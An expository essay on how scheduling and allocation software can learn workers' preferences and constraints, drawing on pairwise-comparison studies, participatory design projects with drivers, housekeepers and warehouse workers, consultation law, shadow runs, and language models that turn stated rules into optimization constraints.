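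The most direct way to learn workers' preferences is to ask for them. In *Accelerated windowing for the crew rostering problem with machine learning* (2025), pilots attach weights to the flights and three-day vacations they want. Each pilot has a similar total weight to distribute, so nobody can mark everything as vital. It is simpler still to have a worker rank a few options, which works well if she already has opinions about them, as she probably does about the tasks in her job. Possible schedules are too numerous to rank and differ in several ways at once, so researchers use pairwise comparison. A worker repeatedly sees two schedules and picks one, and software infers her weights from her choices.

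### From choices to weights

Suppose that each schedule has a list of features, such as weekly hours, and that a worker gives feature $k$ the weight $\beta_k$. The usual model says that her probability of preferring schedule A to schedule B is a logistic function of the weighted differences between them:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\sum_k \beta_k (A_k - B_k)\right)}.$$

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, use the same model for choices between patients who need a kidney.

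A hypothetical worker gives a weight of 0.1 to each weekly hour and 0.5 to each working day that matches last week. Schedule A has 30 hours and four matching days, while B has 36 hours and two. The weighted difference is 0.1 × (30 − 36) + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 0.4, so she picks A with a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.4</sup>), or about 60%. With these weights, one matching day is worth five hours to her. Real software starts with her choices and looks for the weights that make them most probable.

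A weight can't represent a hard constraint, because enough of something else always outweighs it. Even if this worker has no childcare on Sundays, 21 extra hours would still outweigh a weight of −2 for Sunday work. The modeller has to ask about such constraints separately.

### A food charity's dispatching rules

The method that researchers later used with shift workers comes from work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organizations such as food pantries. Dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year with the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipients, building a model of how each person would weigh a longer drive against greater need.

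The researchers selected the features that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the time since the last donation. Each of the 23 participants then answered 40 to 50 comparisons between invented recipients. Many then wrote their own scoring rules and answered further comparisons. Finally, fifteen participants chose between the model learned from their answers and their own rules, without knowing which was which, and ten picked the learned model.

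The researchers also tested both kinds of model on 50 new comparisons. For the 14 participants with results, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average, and the participants' own rules predicted 78%. Results varied widely between people. For one volunteer, the learned model predicted only 56% of answers, compared with 80% for the volunteer's own rules.

How people were asked also affected their answers. One staff member's written rules favoured poor areas, but when she compared particular recipients, she thought about the day's driving and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model learned from her comparisons as the more realistic one. But a model can predict someone's choices well without being the policy that person wants. A participant from a recipient organization kept his own rules, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%, because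 he thought a policy should follow from principles rather than individual cases.

Comparisons can also correct mistaken assumptions about other people's priorities. The charity's staff had expected volunteers to care most about travel time, but according to *WeBuildAI*, some volunteers gave the recipients' needs just as much weight. One staff member suggested that she had mainly been hearing from the volunteers who minded the driving.

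### Shift workers' own models

In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021) applied the method to shift work. This seems to be the first direct attempt to build workers' own models for scheduling software. They interviewed nine shift workers and two managers in fast food, retail and healthcare, and chose the models' features based on the interviews and earlier research. Another 25 shift workers then used a web tool to build their models, and three other managers commented on it.

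The workers began by ranking their tasks. Of the 18 who worked as cashiers, six liked that task most and five liked it least, so a single weight for cashier work would have suited few of them. The workers then said how important each schedule feature was, including total hours, preferred shift times, weekend work and whether the days stayed the same each week, before comparing pairs of schedules. They did the same for fairness rules, choosing which of two colleagues should get a shift based on features such as reliability, seniority and having received fewer hours than requested.

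| | Schedule preferences | Fairness rules |
|---|---|---|
| Features available | 6 | 7 |
| Average number of comparisons per worker | 28 | 34 |
| Average cross-validated accuracy | 56% | 84% |
| Workers who preferred the learned weights to their stated ones | 15 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

Cross-validation means fitting the weights to some of a worker's answers and testing them on the rest. Random guessing would predict half the answers correctly on average, so 56% accuracy is weak. Over 28 comparisons, that is about 16 correct predictions instead of 14, and guessing would get at least 16 right 29% of the time. The average over 25 workers is less likely to be due to chance, but for a typical worker the model was barely better than guessing.

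Inconsistent answers probably explain only part of this. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 people changed their answers to repeated questions 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. If the shift workers had changed theirs as often, a perfect model could still have predicted about 80% of their choices. They may have been less consistent, since some were still working out what they wanted. But the formula may also suit schedules badly because it adds up the features separately, whereas a worker might want more hours only up to 30, or mind weekend work only during the school term. Lee and colleagues concluded that schedule preferences were more complex than they had expected, and suggested models that allow for such conditions. The fairness rules were easier to predict, perhaps because most workers looked first at whether a colleague was reliable or performed well.

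Despite the low accuracy, several workers said the exercise had shown them what mattered to them. One retail worker initially gave the most importance to total hours and a steady number of days. The weights learned from her choices ranked working only on weekdays first and total hours second to last, and she agreed with them. "Other things were actually important to me," she said. Many shift workers just receive a schedule, so they may never have had to choose between more hours and free weekends. Making those choices could help workers understand their own preferences even if it gives the software little useful information. The retail worker planned to tell her manager what she had discovered.

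The workers' approval is weaker evidence that the models were right. Unlike the participants at the food charity, the workers could see the weights the software had learned. The tool also showed the model's accuracy, but they paid more attention to the weights and judged whether those looked right. People may also trust a model too much because they helped to make it, a risk that *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) raises in its subtitle.

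### Conditions missing from the comparisons

Like inverse reward design, pairwise comparison can adjust the weights of listed features but can't add a feature that nobody has named. None of the six schedule features describes the rest between a closing shift and an opening shift the next morning. If two schedules differ only in this, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, even if the worker would hate one of them.

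Researchers can discover a constraint missing from the features only in the interviews that supply those features, or when a worker objects aloud while comparing schedules. Lee and colleagues gave workers a chance to object by having a researcher watch each session and ask about their reasoning. A tool that recorded only clicks would miss such objections. Workers could also raise missing constraints in workshops where they propose the features themselves.

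A condition that somebody mentions may still be left out of the model. The rule used at the food charity was to keep factors that came up often and had reliable data, which would exclude a problem known to one driver or a condition with no field in the database. One of the charity's staff gave the example of a recipient who "loves peaches" and makes pies with them. Nearly all the participants wanted a human dispatcher to make the final decision, because a dispatcher might know things that weren't in the model.

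Poor predictions can be a sign that the model is missing a feature, as in Bobu and colleagues' robot experiments. A missing feature has little chance to affect workers' answers, though, when the schedules are invented and the tool shows only the listed features. A company could instead have workers compare real past schedules, with exact times and colleagues' names. If a worker kept choosing against the model's predictions, an interviewer could ask what she had noticed.

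A broader objection is that workers may want something that isn't among the options they are asked to compare. In *Can worker preferences be encoded in algorithmic management tools?* (2024), written for the Institute for the Future of Work, the philosopher Charlotte Unruh gives the example of a worker who cares about her shift pattern but can enter preferences only about kinds of task. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* (2020) uses the example of software that assigns students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences is too narrow a form of participation. A shift worker might similarly want the employer to hire another person when every schedule on offer is understaffed.

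### Combining preferences and settling conflicts

At the food charity, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the software combined the rankings with a voting method called the Borda rule. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. If one model ranks them a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, b wins with three points, ahead of a with two and c with one. Participants thought some groups should have more say than others, and on average gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes and donors 11%. When the researchers applied the combined model to 1,760 past donations, it spread them more evenly than the dispatchers had and sent more to poor areas. Its median trip was also shorter, at 5.5 miles compared with 6.15.

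A vote is less useful for a roster, where workers compete for the same shifts. If seven people want a morning shift that needs three, their models all rank that shift first, but four of them still can't have it. The allocator also needs a rule for deciding whose preferences go unmet. One worker in Lee and colleagues' study said he would work "basically any day", so software that maximized total satisfaction might give him every shift his colleagues disliked. The three managers preferred to satisfy everyone about equally, and suggested taking turns.

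*Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with three nurses at a retirement home, followed by a survey of 51 healthcare workers, mostly in Germany. When asked what fairness in shift scheduling meant, 49% of those surveyed mentioned only equality, 22% only need, and another 22% both. None mentioned rewarding people for their work.

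The survey then described conflicts in which two colleagues wanted the same day off. For example, one had a doctor's appointment and the other had recently been granted few wishes. Participants rated decisions based on need as the fairest, at an average of 5.06 out of 7, followed by 4.57 for equality and 4.11 for rewarding effort. A modeller who had asked only the general question might have built an allocator that equalized free weekends at the expense of needs such as medical appointments.

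These results seem to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that workers put reliability and performance first, but the two groups were answering different questions. The American shift workers were deciding who should get a paid shift, and the care workers were deciding who should get a day off. A worker may think a reliable colleague has earned more hours without thinking she has a better claim to a free Saturday. Fairness weights learned for one decision may therefore be wrong for the other. Bieri and Matt have since refined the list of what healthcare workers consider fair, as a basis for scheduling software (*Algorithmic Fairness in Shift Scheduling*, 2025).

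Participants also gave a higher rating when the two colleagues settled the conflict together (4.84) than when the system decided (4.33). This difference could be due to chance, because each participant saw only one kind of decision. Uhde and colleagues recommend that software find conflicts and list the legal solutions, then leave the choice to the workers. This approach has its own risks. One young nurse had heard colleagues say she could "easily work 12 or 13 days in a row" because she had no other obligations.

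### Changing preferences

A model of workers' preferences learned in March may be wrong by June, when a student's term ends or a worker's childcare falls through. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a study of projects that involve the public in designing AI, calls such models "fossilized preference models". Preferences can also change while people are answering questions. One developer described people who at first cared only about resources near their own homes, but began to consider poverty and income as they made comparisons. A single set of weights fitted to all their answers may then describe neither their early priorities nor their later ones.

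Some changes in people's answers are just noise. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants hardly ever changed their answers to clear-cut cases, but in controversial ones they departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time. In the larger study by Keswani and colleagues, some people came to rely on fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random. If a worker has changed her mind, the allocator should use her latest answers, but if she was tired, it should average them. Her choices alone may not show which happened, so someone has to ask her.

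Having a worker repeat a few comparisons every month or so would at least show whether the model still predicts her answers. Schedules she finds hard to choose between would make poor test questions, because people's answers to these vary most.

### Privacy, exaggeration and use

Deciding by need requires personal information. A nurse interviewed by Uhde and colleagues didn't want everyone to know why she wanted to swap a shift, though she also thought people would accept decisions more easily if they understood the reasons. Weights reveal less than reasons do, but an employer could still use them to find out who would put up with the worst shifts. However, one manager in Lee and colleagues' study thought a tool might be easier for new workers who were nervous about speaking to a manager.

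Workers could also exaggerate their preferences. *WeBuildAI* argues that this would bring little benefit at the food charity, because each model was one of many votes on a large number of unpredictable decisions. In a roster, a worker's model directly affects her own shifts, so she has more to gain. Fixed budgets like the pilots' limit exaggeration, though a worker could still put her whole budget on the most popular shift and say nothing about the ones she expects to get anyway.

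Lee and colleagues did not use their models to schedule anyone's work, and the food charity's model had been tested only on past donations when the researchers published it. A group at the Technical University of Munich has gone further towards practical use, working with stated preferences. Its prototype, which Unruh helped develop, lets workers distribute points among categories such as travel, then searches for a schedule that respects their priorities while covering every shift with qualified staff. *Accommodating Employee Preferences in Algorithmic Worker-Workplace Allocation* describes a short survey for collecting preferences from logistics workers. Haid, Berchtel and colleagues, in *Development of human-centered scheduling in logistics*, report applying preference-based planning once in a logistics area and once in a hospital, with "promising results".

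To test learned weights in a shadow run, a company could build next month's roster with and without them and ask each worker which version she would rather work. She should see complete rosters, including details the model ignores, and have space to write that she could not work either one.

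## Design projects and consultation with workers before launch

In participatory design, workers help decide what a system should do, whereas preference tools let them choose between schedules after somebody else has decided which features to show. The approach began with trade unions in Scandinavia. In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard helped the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union study the planning and control systems that employers were bringing into its members' factories. Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. These projects gave union representatives the knowledge to negotiate, but the representatives were usually responding to systems that others had designed.

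In the UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to 1985, researchers from Sweden and Denmark worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union to design alternative computer tools for the typographers who laid out newspaper pages. They began in the usual way, by interviewing people and writing requirements and system descriptions. Pelle Ehn, one of the researchers, later judged that this had not worked well. A typographer can't easily connect a diagram of data flows with the job of fitting a late story onto a page, so can say little about what the diagram lacks.

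The team then built mock-up workstations from materials such as plywood and paper to stand in for computers that didn't exist yet. Somebody changed the picture on the "screen" by hand as a typographer worked through a page. When the typographer needed something the mock-up didn't allow, they had to stop, and everyone could see where. A requirements list depends on people remembering and stating each condition, but typographers using the mock-up could rely on the details of their skill without attending to them, as Polanyi describes, until they reached one the mock-up didn't support. Paper was also easy to change, for typographers as much as for programmers.

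The evidence for mock-ups is mainly the researchers' own account, because no comparison group of typographers worked from requirements alone. The UTOPIA tool was also meant for people who would decide how to use it, whereas an allocator makes decisions for workers. The closest thing to a mock-up of an allocator is a concrete plan. A hotel could write its rooms on cards, lay them out in the order the software would choose, and ask a housekeeper to talk through her day.

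### What ride-hail drivers would change

Uber and Lyft use software to match drivers with riders. Zhang, Boltz and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers*, asked 24 drivers how they would redesign it. Nineteen took part in focus groups or interviews, where they compared five pairs of ride requests. They first saw what Uber's app shows, such as the time to the pick-up and the rider's rating, and then extra details it could show, such as how often the rider cancels. This is a useful way to look for missing fields, because an extra detail that changes a driver's choice is one that matters and that the app leaves out.

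Sixteen drivers, 11 of them from the first stage, then each joined one of four design sessions. The researchers gave them five problems, including how the platform matches rides and how it handles a dispute with a passenger. For each problem, the drivers split into three groups and spent ten minutes coming up with ideas, which a facilitator recorded on digital notes.

Several of the conditions drivers raised could go straight into a matching algorithm. One driver wanted to avoid trips that took him away from home at the end of a shift. Uber has a setting for this, but many drivers said it didn't work reliably. Others pointed out that their car is their workplace and has no toilet or kitchen. They suggested reminders to take a break, with directions to a suitable place, and one proposed that a driver who took a break should get priority for the next ride. Priority would reduce the work drivers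 lose by taking a break, which a reminder alone would not do.

Some drivers preferred long trips because short ones earned too little, while others preferred short trips so that they could get out and stretch their legs. A driver's preference could also change during the week, because Uber pays bonuses for completing a set number of rides, which makes short trips more attractive to everyone. An allocator that gives trip length a fixed weight would therefore suit few drivers for long.

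The platform already has each passenger's destination, but drivers usually don't see it until the pick-up. Uber does show the direction and duration of trips to drivers in the higher tiers of its rewards programme. Drivers who can't see where a trip is going can't make up for whatever the matching algorithm leaves out.

Even so, more drivers asked for hints, such as the direction and rough length of a trip, than for the exact destination. One said that some Chicago neighbourhoods already suffered discrimination, and that showing every driver the destination might make it worse. Other drivers wanted to avoid areas where they feared carjacking. A rule based on their fears would protect some drivers but leave some passengers without a ride, so eliciting drivers' knowledge well isn't enough to decide whether to adopt it.

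The drivers had to redesign an algorithm without knowing how it worked. Seven thought it considered only the time to the pick-up, while others believed it was random or favoured drivers with high ratings. Many also said they would share figures such as earnings per mile but not their own strategies, which one called their "special sauce". The sessions produced ideas but no working system, and no platform took part.

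### Hotel prototypes that changed on a second look

Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Wellbeing*, used prototypes much as UTOPIA used mock-ups. Between 2020 and 2022, they worked with 75 housekeepers, all women and union members, who used the room-assignment app UpKeep. Sixty-nine attended one of three 90-minute workshops. Five who knew the app especially well also had two one-hour video sessions each. In the first, each housekeeper described her workarounds and the features she wanted. The researchers drew these as app screens, and in the second session she reviewed her own ideas and the other housekeepers'.

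Some of the conditions, such as pushing a 400-pound cart between floors, were familiar from other hotels, but others were less obvious. Housekeepers clean faster in their own section because they know the rooms. One explained that she deep-cleans every unfamiliar room after checkout because she can't tell when it was last deep-cleaned. A room that has gone four days without service takes much longer to clean than one cleaned the day before, but both may count as an ordinary checkout. Linen shortages can make a room impossible to finish.

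A housekeeper named Dulce said that she and her colleagues had asked for a lighter room, one where the guest is staying another night, after every two checkouts so that they could recover. This rule is easy to write as a constraint, but whether a plan can meet it depends on the day's rooms. With $s$ lighter rooms, a housekeeper can do at most $2(s+1)$ checkouts without doing three in a row, so eight checkouts need at least three lighter rooms. Many hotels have cut daily cleaning, which leaves fewer lighter rooms. With only one, the limit is four checkouts, and a hard constraint would leave the allocator with no feasible plan for eight. A soft constraint would spread out the recovery time as well as possible, but the hotel might need to reduce the number of checkouts instead.

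In the first session, the housekeepers suggested that new rooms should arrive as requests, with buttons to accept or reject them. When they saw this on a screen in the second session, they realized that nobody could safely press "reject", because a supervisor might treat it as insubordination. Spektor and colleagues add that rooms rejected by senior housekeepers could fall to junior ones. The housekeepers kept the choice only for assignments that required overtime, where they thought a refusal was more realistic. Without the second session, the researchers would have recorded the reject button as something workers wanted.

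All five wanted to choose the order of their rooms. UpKeep already had this feature, so a company could act on the request without building anything, but most of the hotels had not turned it on. Spektor and colleagues did not interview managers or see how each hotel had set up the app, so they couldn't tell whether managers had rejected the feature, didn't know about it or would have had to pay more for it.

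Other ideas would need new software. Each assignment could show the days since the last cleaning and the travel time from the previous room, and the app could disable the "assign" button once a supervisor reached the union contract's limit on checkouts. More complete records would support a housekeeper's complaint about her workload and give an allocator some of the data it lacks. But a record of her movements could also show a manager when she was standing still. Workers may reasonably refuse to supply the data a constraint needs unless the hotel agrees with them on who can use it.

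### Alternating heavy and light pallets

In Danish warehouses, workers who pack goods for shops may lift several tonnes a day, and they take instructions from a computer through a headset or a speaker on a vest. According to *Når chefen er en algoritme* ("When the boss is an algorithm"), a project page from Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment (NFA), developers designed the software to maximize productivity without considering the working environment.

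*Association of objectively measured lifting load with low-back pain, stress, and fatigue* (Bláfoss, Aagaard and colleagues, 2024) compared 85 warehouse workers' daily reports of back pain over 21 days with the warehouse system's records of how many kilograms each person had lifted. The researchers found that the software distributed lifting unevenly, which increased the risk of back pain for those with the heaviest loads. The system's objective took no account of how much each worker lifted, although the system already recorded it.

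*When the manager is an algorithm* (Bláfoss, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement called the Ergorithm, which gives each pallet an "ErgoScore" between 0 and 1. Pallets of heavy goods stored close together score above 0.5, and pallets of light goods spread over a longer distance score below it. The software alternates between the two kinds to keep each worker's average at 0.5.

Suppose eight pallets have scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. If one worker gets the first four and another the last four, their averages are 0.75 and 0.25. If each gets 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 in that order, both average 0.5 and neither has two heavy pallets in a row. In simulations with warehouse data, workers' daily scores and the kilograms they lifted varied less from person to person under this approach than under the existing algorithms, and productivity did not fall.

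The researchers also held focus groups with managers and workers. The workers liked the idea but worried about meeting their productivity targets. They disagreed with the researchers about which pallets were good, because they were thinking about targets while the researchers were thinking about physical strain. A pallet of light goods scattered around the warehouse is easier on the back, but it may be slow to pack.

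This disagreement affects workers' records as well as the names. Suppose a light pallet takes 30 minutes and a heavy one 20, and the target is one pallet every 25 minutes. A worker who alternates meets the target exactly over each pair. But if the company checks every pallet separately, she misses the target on every light one. The new algorithm would then help her back but damage her record. To avoid this, the company would have to change how it judges workers, rather than how it allocates work, by measuring the target over at least two pallets. The researchers could have kept refining their formula without noticing the problem, because the formula measured what they considered a bad pallet.

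The results published in 2025 were preliminary. The project was due to run until the end of September 2026, and its aims include accounting for what a worker lifted on previous days and giving workers more influence over their tasks. The simulations show that the software can even out the load, but not whether workers would have less back pain or would follow its instructions.

### Consultation over a simulated system

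In the Danish project, workers commented on a design that researchers had already chosen. In the OECD experiment by Milanez, workers, managers and works council representatives at three German manufacturing firms could choose the design together. (A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them within a firm.) Participants used a computer simulation of an algorithmic management system to see how different design features affected productivity and job quality, then discussed the features as a group and tried to agree on a set.

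A simulation like this makes a trade-off concrete. In a hotel version, participants might see that limiting a housekeeper to three floor changes per shift delays one early check-in by ten minutes. A manager who expected much longer delays might then accept the limit, and a housekeeper who wanted no floor changes might see what the three allowed changes achieve.

The groups agreed on a design, and Milanez reports that participants judged it to preserve the firm's productivity gains while improving job quality. Nobody has measured a working system built to that design. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, make the stronger claim that consultation preserved the productivity gains. Milanez also calls for further experiments with more participants, in other sectors and countries. Germany may be an unusually favourable place to start, since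 Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, points out that its law offers good conditions for workers to make themselves heard.

The experiment is better evidence about settling conflicts than about finding omitted constraints. A simulation contains only the conditions its developers put into it, so the group may agree on a plan that wouldn't work in practice. Somebody has to notice that the simulated day looks wrong and say so, as the nurses did with the labour-ward program.

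### Shadow runs

A shadow run replaces the simulated workplace with the real one. Each day, the allocator produces a plan from the data it would use after launch, while the dispatcher plans the work as before. Workers get paid time to read the allocator's plan and mark anything they wouldn't do. An interviewer asks them why, and the modeller checks the answer and corrects the model. The allocator then plans the same day again, because fixing one flaw can expose another. For example, once the hotel has entered the lift time, the new plan might keep a housekeeper on one floor but give her eight checkouts in a row.

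How long a shadow run should last depends on how often a constraint matters. Suppose an omitted constraint spoils the plan on a fraction $p$ of days, and that workers notice the flaw with probability $q$ when it occurs. If the days are independent, the chance of finding the constraint within $n$ days is

$$1 - (1 - pq)^n.$$

| How often the constraint spoils a plan | 20 days, workers always notice | 20 days, workers notice half the time | 60 days, workers notice half the time |
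|---|---|---|---|
| One working day in 5 | 99% | 88% | Over 99% |
| One working day in 20 | 64% | 40% | 78% |
| Two working days in 250 | 15% | 8% | 21% |

A month of shadow running should catch most of the problems that come up every week, but few of those that come up twice a year. Choosing which days to test would help more with rare problems than tripling the length of the run. A company could have the allocator plan last year's most difficult days, such as the day of a flood or a music festival, and show those plans to people who were there. However, workers may have forgotten details that the company never recorded, such as which rooms had glitter in the carpet.

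The value of $q$ depends on who reads the plans and how much they can see. A housekeeper who looks only at her own list can't tell that a colleague needs the same lift at the same time. At the turbine factory, the scheduler sent his plans to every department, and the same could be done in a shadow run. Readers also get tired, and someone who has approved 19 good plans may skim the twentieth. It would make sense to give them fewer plans, starting with those that differ most from what the dispatcher did.

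Some flaws in an allocator's plan show up only when people do the work. A worker reading a task list may not realize that making the ninth bed will hurt, or that twelve items will fit into a box in only one arrangement. A company can find more of these flaws by asking volunteers to try the plan for a day, free to abandon it at any time.

None of this helps if the company launches the system regardless, as the London Ambulance Service did after a staged introduction had revealed a problem. A shadow run needs someone with the authority to postpone the launch, and a rule agreed in advance about when to do so. One possible rule is to postpone the launch until workers have found no new serious flaw in 20 plans in a row. Serious flaws could still remain. Even if workers noticed every flaw, a constraint that spoils one plan in 20 would have a 36% chance of spoiling none of those plans.

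### Whether consultation comes early enough

Workers can try out a system before launch only if the employer lets them, but in some places the law gives them a right to be involved. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say in how working hours are distributed and in the use of technology that can monitor workers. Employers must also discuss planned technical systems with the council early enough for its suggestions to influence the planning. *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, from I.M.U., a research institute that supports workers' representatives, proposes tools for these discussions, including checklists and a moderated dialogue about a system's specification. If that dialogue covered the objective and the list of constraints, workers could comment on both before anyone wrote the software.

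For gig work, the EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems or substantially change their use. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). The directive doesn't cover a hotel that uses an app to assign rooms to its own employees. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that no existing EU law covers all such tools in conventional jobs. At the end of November 2026, the European Commission hoped to adopt its Quality Jobs Act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December.

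Even where employers must consult workers, they may do so too late to affect the system's objective. Aloisi and De Stefano write that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and they want collective bargaining to cover its design as well. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report that employers in British call centres often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt AI. The software in those call centres scores calls rather than assigning tasks, but consultation seems likely to follow the decision wherever a company buys a finished product.

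Surveys can make consultation with workers look more common than it is. In the OECD's survey of managers, 63% of firms said they consulted workers about algorithmic management. According to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, these firms mainly consulted managers. Managers may know a lot about staffing and deadlines, but they are less likely than other workers to know practical details such as which lift is slow.

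How much workers can change depends on when the employer consults them. While a vendor is designing the software, workers could influence its objective and the kinds of constraint it can represent. Once the employer is choosing between products, workers can reject one that shows a single room at a time. After the purchase, they can usually affect only the settings that the vendor has provided. The Las Vegas housekeepers got what they wanted partly because the software already had a suitable feature. An employer that insisted on a shadow run before signing the contract could still ask the vendor for changes or decline to sign.

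The employer may have no control over the software, as the Swedish taxi drivers found. Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to keep employers responsible for software they buy from vendors. In a case like the taxi drivers', the customer that sets the schedules would also have to take part.

### Small groups and limited power

Most of these projects involved few people. One housekeeper is enough to report a slow lift, but it takes more to establish what housekeepers in general prefer. If only 60% of all housekeepers wanted to choose their own order, five picked at random would all want it about 8% of the time. The researchers invited the five in the prototyping sessions because they were fluent with the app and had strong views about improving it, so they were not a random sample.

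Choosing participants this way affects which constraints come up. Most of the 75 housekeepers were heavily involved in making changes at their workplaces. Spektor and colleagues note that people who struggle with the app's basic functions may have quite different needs. An expert may ask for a better way to reorder her rooms, while a colleague who can't read the app's language needs someone to explain its instructions. But fluent users had discovered the useful settings and workarounds that other housekeepers first learned about in the workshops. A company could interview the two groups separately and compare their answers.

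Zhang and colleagues deliberately recruited more women and non-binary drivers than a typical group would contain. They cite a 2014 figure that 13.8% of Uber drivers were women, or about three in a group of 24. They included seven, and five of them talked about their safety, such as avoiding night work or being more alert at night. With only one or two women, the researchers might have mistaken this for an individual worry. Including more people from small groups makes it easier to find constraints, although a sample that matches the workforce is best for counting how many people share a preference.

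Neither the drivers nor the room attendants got a new system from the design sessions, and the Danish and German projects reported results only from simulations. Spektor and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of research doesn't always bring participants tangible results, although the housekeepers had joined in the hope of improving their work. Without results from actual use, nobody can say what share of the important constraints the sessions found.

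Participants may also lack the power to make anyone act on what they say. The housekeepers recognized this when they gave up the reject button, which better drawings would not have made safe to press. A company can also use a workshop to claim workers' approval for a system it has already chosen. UTOPIA's researchers tried to avoid this by working with a union, which could take the results into negotiations, but a union still needs an employer that will negotiate. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) compared efforts in several countries and found that they were more effective where employers had less freedom to avoid an agreement, workers had support for speaking collectively, and unions included different groups of workers.

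Workers also reveal less when speaking up could harm them or their colleagues. One housekeeper hesitated to report problems such as missing linen because other workers would have to run around to fix them. Design sessions could therefore produce better information if the employer agrees beforehand to protect quotas and limit the use of personal data.

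## Language models that question workers and write constraints

Interviews and design sessions take a lot of people's time, and afterwards a modeller still has to turn what workers said into formulas. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help conduct the interviews, which means asking questions, following up vague answers and deciding when to stop. They could also help translate the answers into constraints that a solver can use. A language model can be good at translating but poor at interviewing. Even if it translates every stated rule perfectly, the roster may not work if nobody mentioned the slow lift.

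### From speech to a constraint

Suppose a warehouse supervisor says, "Never send the new hire alone to the night dock." In the allocator's model, $x_{w,t}$ is 1 if worker $w$ works on the dock on night $t$, and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, the sentence means that a new hire $n$ can work there only if somebody else does too:

$$x_{n,t} \le \sum_{w \ne n} x_{w,t} \quad \text{for every new hire } n \text{ and night } t.$$

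Two new hires would satisfy this constraint by keeping each other company, which is probably not what the supervisor had in mind. If $E$ is the set of experienced workers, a stricter version is

$$x_{n,t} \le \sum_{w \in E} x_{w,t} \quad \text{for every new hire } n \text{ and night } t.$$

Choosing the wrong version can do a lot of harm, because the solver will exploit the difference if it saves money. Say the dock needs two people, and a new hire costs 150 dollars a night and an experienced worker 200. Two new hires cost 300 dollars and a mixed pair costs 350, so under the first constraint the solver would send two new hires as often as it could.

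The sentence leaves other questions open too.

| Words | What the language model should ask | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "the new hire" | Is this about one person, or anyone in their first few weeks? How many weeks? | Whether the model needs everyone's start date |
| "alone" | Does a guard in the next building count as company? | Who appears on the right-hand side |
| "night" | What if the colleague goes home at 2 a.m.? | Whether the rule must hold every hour |
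| "never" | If the only experienced worker is ill, should the dock close? | Whether the constraint is hard or soft |

Asking why the rule exists is also useful. If new hires can't work alone because they have no forklift licence, the constraint should refer to licences so that it also covers an experienced worker whose licence has expired.

If the rule is soft, it needs a penalty weight, which people rarely state as a number. *ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark for soft constraints, includes nurse rosters in which the software must infer weights from phrases. *ASTOR* replaced published weights of 1, 2 and 3 with "slightly prefers", "prefers" and "strongly prefers". A real nurse has no such weight in mind, so a company would still need to show people the resulting rosters, as the developers at Suita did.

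### A scheduling engine built on modellers' knowledge

Li, Zhang and Mak-Hau (2025) report the most detailed test of translation for staff scheduling in *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge*. Their system, SMILO, translates a written description of a scheduling problem into an optimization model. The experts in the title are optimization specialists, not the workers being scheduled.

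For each type of problem, these experts draw up a "modelling graph", which shows the components such a problem can have and how they depend on one another. The graph for shift scheduling includes periods, shifts, minimum staffing, breaks and overtime. The experts also write a description of each component, instructions for extracting the relevant facts from a text, and templates for the formulas.

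SMILO then works in three stages. In the first, a language model splits the description into sentences and matches each one to up to three components in the graph. The matched components determine which facts to look for, such as the minimum number of staff in each period. In the second, the model extracts those facts one task at a time. SMILO adds any earlier task that a later one depends on, which can make up for a component missed in the first stage. In the third, ordinary code calculates the coefficients and fills in the templates, so the model never writes a formula.

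In one test problem, a police department needs 12, 8, 6 and 15 officers in the four six-hour periods of a day that starts at midnight. A 12-hour shift costs $144 and an 18-hour shift costs $252. SMILO listed all eight possible shifts, including those that run past midnight. GPT-4o, the language model SMILO uses, left those shifts out when it had to write the whole optimization model from a short prompt. The cheapest plan costs $3,132 a day with the correct model and $3,888 with the incomplete one. The more expensive plan still covers every period, so a manager might not notice the error.

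Li and colleagues tested SMILO on ten shift-scheduling problems and ten problems about days off, running each one five times. It produced a model with the correct optimal value in 90% of runs. GPT-4o alone did so in 39% of runs with the short prompt and 42% with a more detailed one. SMILO failed on the same two problems every time, so the repeats add little information. With only 20 problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. GPT-4o is now an old language model, and newer ones probably need less help.

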